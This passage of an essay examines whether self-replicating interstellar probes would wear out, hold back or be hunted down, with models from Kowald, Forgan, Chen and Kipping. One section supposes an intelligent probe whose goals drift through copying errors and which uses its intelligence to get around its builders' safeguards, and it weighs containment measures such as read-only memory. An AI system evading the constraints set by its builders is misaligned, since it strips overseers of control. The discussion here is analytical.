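Here S is how well a probe of generation n works, q is the fraction of function that survives each copying, and T is the time to make the next copy. The constant k sets the overall copying speed. When S falls to S<sub>d</sub>, copying stops. Kowald assumed that each copy loses 5% of its function (q = 0.95), that a probe fails when it is down to 10%, and that the first copy takes 500 years. If stars are 5 light years apart and probes fly at 1% of the speed of light, the probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000. They stop after 45 generations, about 225 light years from home.

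The result depends heavily on the 5% loss per copy, which Kowald chose for illustration. In the same model, the probes could last for 20,000 generations only if they lost no more than about 0.01% of their function each time. Kowald also assumes that every copy is worse than its parent, although ribosomes show that copying machinery can work equally well from one generation to the next.

Kowald accepted that builders could also make a probe whose accuracy holds steady, but he thought none would choose to. Greater accuracy takes more quality checks and equipment, which makes each copy slower to build. People want results within their own lifetimes, and distant stars matter less to them than near ones, so a sensible builder would choose a faster probe that eventually wears out. This argument depends on what builders want, and Tipler needs only one civilization patient enough to build the more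 accurate probe. Kowald assumed that even without aging, accidents and disease would limit lives to about a thousand years, but intelligent machines might be willing to wait much longer.

Ellery first replied to Kowald that error-correcting codes would keep the instructions intact. That does not address Kowald's objection, because perfect instructions do not help a probe whose tools can no longer follow them. Three years later, Ellery gave a better reply, adding that precise measurement and calibration could maintain the quality of manufacturing. If a probe checks its tools against something it did not inherit, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom, it can correct its parent's inaccuracies instead of adding to them. Human engineers have used crude machines to build more precise ones for centuries. Ellery did not estimate how much longer each copy would take to make with the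 extra measurement.

Making more copies could also help. Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, reexamined the claim that probes must fail after a certain number of generations. Ellery cites him for the condition that probes keep spreading as long as they replicate faster than they fail. If each probe sends out two copies, more than half must succeed. Extra copies can make up for random accidents, but not for a decline that affects every copy, because eventually too few will succeed.

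If Kowald is right, wear would protect the Galaxy from runaways too. A runaway that started from a single one-tonne machine and doubled 45 times would use up about as much material as an asteroid 30 kilometers across, and then stop. But in his model, every probe in a generation has the same quality. In practice some copies would be better than others, and those would build more and better copies. Builders who relied on wear to stop a runaway would be hoping that this selection never started.

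### Would an intelligent probe stop itself?

Wiley thought Sagan and Newman had underestimated the machines. He accused them of "biological bias", an often unconscious belief that computers can never match the mental abilities of humans. He expected an advanced civilization's probes to recognize and stop any dangerous offspring. He argued that if we cannot imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans turning the Galaxy into copies of themselves, we should not expect the probes to do it either.

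The test depends on the word "wise". Intelligence helps a probe achieve its aims but does not determine them. If a copying error changed a probe's aims and left its intelligence intact, the probe would have no reason to regard its offspring as abnormal. It might even use its intelligence to get around the safeguards, for example by writing an unencrypted version of its construction plans. A normal parent could spot the fault while building the offspring, but could do little once the offspring had left for another star. The test also concerns the original explorers, while the danger comes from their descendants thousands of generations later.

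*[LINK] Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, noted that Wiley's paper discusses objections related to friendly AI (FAI), or machine intelligence with goals that are safe for humans. The connection is a good one, because Wiley assumes that the builders have already solved the problem of giving machines safe goals. His preferred scenario is a brilliant probe created for "benevolent galactic exploration".

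Ellery would rather limit what the probe can do. He argues that it would have to inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs to escape its programming, and that engineers could restrict these abilities. He suggests storing its control system in read-only memory so that it cannot learn new behavior. But he also wants the probe to adapt to unfamiliar planetary systems, which he says implies learning or evolution. In 2025 Ellery described the task as building an AI capable enough to run the probe but constrained enough not to do harm. He called this goal "ethical AI", but the term does not specify a way to achieve it.

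None of the checks on copying would help if the original design was flawed. A checksum shows that a copy matches its parent, and an error-correcting code restores the program to what it was. If the first probe had no limit on reproduction, or had one that failed in a situation its builders never tested, these methods would preserve the flaw in every descendant.

The builders might be able to correct the program later. Ellery points out that they could broadcast new designs for the probes to install, and a radio signal travels faster than any probe. But the probes would have to keep listening for signals and act on them, and the builders would have to leave part of the program open to change. That part would lose the protection of read-only memory, so an error or somebody else's signal could also alter it.

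## Would every civilization hold back, and what does an intact Galaxy show?

One launch is enough to put probes at every star, so voluntary restraint prevents this only if every civilization holds back. How likely that is depends on how many civilizations there have been and whether they decide independently.

### A million refusals

Suppose that a million civilizations have been able to launch self-replicating probes, and that each did so with probability q, whatever the others did. The chance that none launched is

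(1 − q)<sup>1,000,000</sup>

For an even chance that every civilization holds back, q must be about one in 1.4 million. If q were one in 100,000, that chance would fall to about one in 22,000. Wiley assumed that at least a tenth of the societies able to launch would do so. On that assumption, seven societies able to launch would be enough to make a launch more likely than not.

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, raised this objection before Tipler introduced probes. He imagined that the inhabitants of a planet of the star Vega stayed home in 600,000 BC because they preferred spiritual contemplation. A thousand years later their descendants might have wanted to travel, and one planet's preference would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. An explanation that worked 90% of the time would still fail. If each of the million civilizations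 reconsidered a thousand times, there would be a billion decisions, and the chance of a launch at each one would have to be even lower, below 7×10<sup>-10</sup>.

Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, named this mistake the "monocultural fallacy": taking a motive that might suit one culture of one species and applying it to every culture of every species. They added that restraint is more believable if only a few spacefaring species have ever existed, but anyone who argues this concedes Hart's conclusion that such species are rare.

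A civilization may not decide as a unit. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, argued that once technology is good enough, a few individuals could build the probes illegally. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin pointed out in *Xenology* that settlers who restrain themselves can't force those who travel farther to do the same, and that the selfish ones are likely to spread faster. He was writing about settlers who ruin planets, but the same applies to those who build probes.

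### A danger that everyone can see

The calculation assumes that civilizations decide independently, and Sagan and Newman's best answer is to challenge that assumption. Exponential growth works the same way everywhere, so each civilization can foresee the danger of runaway replication without hearing from any other. That gives them all the same reason to hold back, unlike a taste for contemplation, which might be peculiar to Vega.

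This meets a standard that their critics set. Brin (1983), in *The Great Silence*, judged explanations of the Fermi paradox by a principle of non-exclusiveness, which a lecture summary of his paper gives as "diversity will prevail unless some mechanism exists to enforce conformity". Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, restated the principle as a preference for explanations that need few independent causes. By this test, a gamma-ray burst that sterilizes much of the Galaxy is a good explanation, while nuclear war on every inhabited planet is a poor one because each war has to start separately.

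A common cause changes the arithmetic a great deal. Let c be the probability that the danger is so plain that everyone who understands it refuses to launch. The chance of an intact Galaxy is then

c + (1 − c)(1 − q)<sup>N</sup>

where N is the number of civilizations and q is the chance that each launches if the danger is not so plain. With c at 10%, the answer never falls below 10%, even for a billion civilizations.

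But c has to be the chance that everyone responds to the danger in the same way, which is much less likely than everyone seeing it. Wright and colleagues note that humanity finds it hard to cooperate even on limiting fossil fuel use in the face of ecological catastrophe. Civilizations may also judge the danger differently. One with good error correction and reliable copy limits would have reason to think its own probes safe, and the better its engineers were, the less the argument would deter it. Another might launch out of fear, hoping to occupy the Galaxy before a more careless civilization did. A common danger makes universal restraint possible even among many civilizations, which independent choices do not, but it is hard to see why c should be close to one.

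Restraint about probes would also resolve only part of the paradox, because it would not explain why no colonists had come. Ćirković notes that self-replicating probes aggravate the paradox, but that it would remain a formidable problem even if they turned out to be unacceptably dangerous.

### Could hunter probes deal with the exceptions?

Sagan and Newman also argued that prudent civilizations could destroy the probes that a reckless one released. Researchers have mostly studied a related idea from the astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand, who proposed in 2005 that copying errors would turn some probes into predators that stop exploring and feed on the rest. Nobody would have to build these predators, but they would face the same practical problem as hunter probes built on purpose, which is catching their prey.

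Wiley thought hunter probes usually couldn't catch runaway ones. Foxes catch rabbits partly because rabbits stop to eat and sleep and don't spend their whole lives running away from one point at top speed, which is almost exactly what probes at the front of an expanding wave do. Hunters could attack only inside planetary systems, because a chase between the stars at a tenth of the speed of light is hopeless, and hunters also have to stop to copy themselves. Suppose a runaway front advances at 0.025 light years a year, like Tipler's fast probes, and hunters set out from the same star 10,000 years later. At equal speed, the hunters stay 250 light years behind forever. Hunters advancing twice as fast would catch up 500 light years from home, but only if they spread in every direction.

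Wiley accepted that predators could lend some support to Chyba and Hand's case. A predator that arises on one side of the home star leaves a "shadow" behind it, a region that the explorer probes never reach, and enough predators on all sides could confine them. But if many civilizations launched probes, the regions they covered would overlap and could still fill the Galaxy. Perfectly lethal predators would eventually kill every defenseless probe, because the probes would run out of room at the Galaxy's edge, but by then the probes would have visited most of its stars.

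Prudent civilizations in the path of the front are better placed to stop the probes, because the probes come to them. But to protect more than their own neighborhood, they would need guards at other stars, and if they guarded every star, there would be a guard in our solar system.

Forgan tested whether predators could thin out the probes enough to hide them. He placed 500 stars in a ring of the Galaxy thought suitable for life, linked them into a network, and put probes and predators at one star. At each star he used the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard description of predators and prey. Without the terms for travel between stars, they are:

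dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = gRP − mP

R is the number of ordinary probes and P the number of predators, both in thousands. Ordinary probes multiply at rate b until they approach K, the number that local resources can support, and predators destroy them at a rate set by d. Predators multiply by eating ordinary probes, at a rate set by g, and wear out at rate m. In his basic run, with time in millions of years, b = 0.6, d = 1.333, K = 20, and g and m are both 1.

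The populations rise and fall in turn, with a period of about nine million years, and then settle down. Setting both equations to zero gives R = m/g = 1 and P ≈ 0.43, or 1,000 probes and about 430 predators at each star. Without predators, each star could have supported 20,000 probes, so the predators reduce the number of probes by 95%.

When Forgan cut the flow of probes between stars to a millionth, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle but reached nearly the same totals. When he let growth rates differ from star to star, the populations kept oscillating. He concluded that predators were "weak at best" as a solution, and he said in Universe Today's *Maybe Self-Replicating Robot Probes are Destroying Each Other* that this seemed to hold however hungry he made the predators.

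Forgan's probes take more than a million years to double. Faster copying would not help to hide them, because in the equations a larger b adds predators without removing any prey. Predators a thousand times better at turning prey into more predators would leave only one ordinary probe per star, but also 450 predators, which we should notice just as easily. Only predators that also each destroyed vastly more prey could empty the Galaxy of both. Evolution might not produce such a machine, but a prudent civilization might design one. Kipping uses Forgan's result to dismiss Sagan and Newman's purpose-built hunters, but Forgan did not model that case.

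Another weakness is that these equations allow fractions of a probe, so a population can sink to a millionth of an individual and then recover, where real machines would have died out. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) mention this in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, but their more basic objection is that the equations make predators starve without prey, as foxes do without rabbits. A mutated probe could presumably still mine asteroids. They added a term that lets predators grow on ordinary resources, and another that steadily turns ordinary probes into predators.

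In Chen and colleagues' main example, ordinary probes grow at a rate of 1, and predators grow at 0.95 on ordinary resources alone, minus 0.2 for those that wear out. Starting from 300 of each, the ordinary probes soon go extinct, and the predators multiply about as fast as the ordinary probes would have if none had mutated. The total therefore hardly falls, and the Galaxy fills with predators instead. Removing the mutation term doesn't change this outcome. Chen and colleagues found that the total stays low only if the predators can't live on ordinary resources, or wear out faster than those resources let them multiply.

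A safe hunter would therefore have to use only other probes as raw material, and run out of material when they were gone. It would have to replicate to keep up with a replicating population, and a copying error that let it use asteroids would make it another runaway probe. A civilization that trusted its engineers to prevent such an error would have little reason to fear ordinary self-replicating probes. Hunters that can't replicate avoid the risk, but each one has to be built separately, and a runaway population of probes can outnumber any fleet built at home.

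A grimmer possibility is that the hunters target civilizations. Brin described probes that wait for new radio signals and then bomb the source, an idea he credited to Gregory Benford. Only one paranoid species would have to build them, so this explanation doesn't require every civilization to behave alike. According to Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984), Brin found only two explanations fully consistent with both the observations and non-exclusiveness. They were these "deadly probes" and an "ecological holocaust", in which waves of settlers ruin the worlds they occupy. Our survival is evidence against a bomber already in the Solar System, but weaker evidence against one farther away. A probe ten light years away that picked up a 1951 television broadcast and set off at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive in 2061.

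### What is an intact Galaxy evidence for?

Michael Gerver's letter to *Physics Today* had already implied that the absence of probes fits an empty Galaxy and one full of civilizations unwilling to build them equally well. It fits just as well if those civilizations hold back out of prudence, but only because that hypothesis assumes their restraint.

A fairer rival to "none" is "many civilizations", with no assumption about how they behave. The probability of an intact Galaxy is then the probability that they all refuse. For a million independent civilizations with q at 7×10<sup>-7</sup>, that probability is one half, so an intact Galaxy favors "none" by only two to one. With q at one in 100,000, it favors "none" by 22,000 to one. If there is a 10% chance that the danger deters everybody, the ratio cannot exceed ten to one. Someone who was already confident that civilizations are common could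 reasonably remain so.

Hart also complained that nobody had proposed a way to test such explanations. Finding another civilization would not tell us why it had stayed away, and a failed search would be equally consistent with civilizations holding back and with there being none.

Observer selection also weakens the inference from our own survival. If runaway probes had consumed the Galaxy before humans evolved, nobody would be here to report it, so any observers will find their own surroundings intact whether runaways are rare or common. Wright and colleagues raise the possibility that advanced life is common in the Universe, but that we could only have arisen in an empty galaxy where we were first.

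Observer selection matters only for probes that would have prevented us from existing. People could evolve alongside probes like Tipler's, so their absence is evidence that nobody launched them, and its strength depends on how well we have searched. The absence of runaway probes from our own Galaxy is much weaker evidence, because we would not be here to observe a Galaxy they had overrun. The more certain it is that every launch ends in catastrophe, as Sagan and Newman feared, the less our survival shows that nobody launches.

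Other galaxies offer a way around this, because we could observe one that machines had transformed without having to live in it. Wright and colleagues were preparing to search for such galaxies by their waste heat. Any civilization that captures a large share of its galaxy's starlight must re-emit that energy, mostly as infrared light. According to Ćirković, surveys of a huge volume of space had by 2009 found no civilization using the energy of a whole galaxy. This is evidence that runaways that would give off such heat are not common, unless they spread at nearly the speed of light, in which case they would reach us soon after we first saw them.

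### One launch per million galaxies

Probes that can cross one galaxy might go on to the next, and Kipping worked out what follows in June 2026. He treated the spread of probes as an infection, meaning any change that spreads by itself and leaves a region without observers. His model has three parameters: how often a galaxy produces a launch, how fast the infection travels, and how long after the Big Bang launches can begin. The fraction of galaxies infected today is

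f = 1 − e<sup>−X</sup>

where X is the expected number of launches that happened early enough and close enough to have reached a typical galaxy, including any within it. If the Universe did not expand, most of X would grow with the cube of the speed and the fourth power of the time available, since a longer period allows more launches and gives each one a larger volume to fill. Expansion slows the infection down, and the full model allows for this.

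| Speed | Launches begin after the Big Bang | Launches needed to fill half the Universe by today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies |
| Nearly c | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies |

The later start allows 2.8 billion years for rocky planets to form, then as long as the Earth took to produce us. Kipping thinks 4.5 billion years is more realistic, since we are unlikely to be the fastest case ever. Half-filling is a tipping point, because ten times as many launches as that requires, or one per 100,000 galaxies at 0.1c, would fill 99.9%.

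If probes had filled half the Universe, any one galaxy would have an even chance of being untouched, so this result can be compared with the calculation for the Milky Way. If every galaxy had a million civilizations, a million galaxies would have 10<sup>12</sup> civilizations, and only one of those civilizations could launch probes. The permitted q drops from 7×10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-12</sup>. Civilizations in other galaxies would have to hold back too, including galaxies we may never visit. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) states that all civilizations except one in 100 quintillion could refuse and it would make no difference. That figure counts stars, not civilizations, and applies to probes traveling at nearly the speed of light. If civilizations are rarer than one per million galaxies, hardly any restraint is needed for slow probes.

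The model also requires more of the probes than Tipler did. At the density Kipping uses, galaxies are typically about 15 million light years apart, so a probe moving at 0.1c would have to survive a crossing of some 150 million years. He does not model how it would survive that long. A launch that stays within its own galaxy would not count towards his totals.

### Reasoning from our own existence

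The conclusion we should draw from being in an untouched region depends on which rule we use for reasoning about observers. Philosophers have not agreed on a rule, and Kipping compares two.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we reason as if we had been picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Observers exist only in untouched regions. Even if infections fill 99.9% of the Universe, every observer is in the remaining 0.1%, so our being there is unsurprising whatever the value of f. Kipping concludes that, under this assumption, we can infer very little from our existence about how often anyone launches probes.

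The Self-Indication Assumption gives more weight to hypotheses on which there are more observers like us. Kipping supposes that launches become more frequent in step with civilizations. If λ is the launch rate, and k stands for the effects of speed and time, then

number of observers ∝ λe<sup>−kλ</sup>

If the rate is very low, hardly any civilizations arise, and if it is very high, infections leave them nowhere to live. The number of civilizations peaks at kλ = 1, where f is about 0.63. On this rule, we should expect to live in a Universe that is already more than half consumed, which means that at least one civilization did not hold back.

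He also considers counting moments of experience instead of observers, so the result also depends on how long civilizations have before the Universe fills. His rough scaling again favors a high launch rate, with many civilizations and an imminent end to all of them, but he cautions that a proper calculation would need the history of stars and the lifetimes of civilizations.

Kipping then argues that the Self-Indication Assumption tacitly supports the infection model. Without infections, the assumption would favor a crowded Universe, which seems to conflict with the silence. Something must therefore be keeping the number of observers down, though he acknowledges that it need not be infections.

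His result assumes that a fixed fraction of civilizations launch probes, which Sagan and Newman disputed. If that fraction can vary, the same rule favors the smallest possible fraction, because a Universe in which almost nobody launches can hold far more civilizations before probes overrun it. The rule would then favor many restrained civilizations, provided they were also quiet enough for us to have missed them. But it would support any hypothesis with enough observers, however weak the other reasons for believing that they would all hold back.
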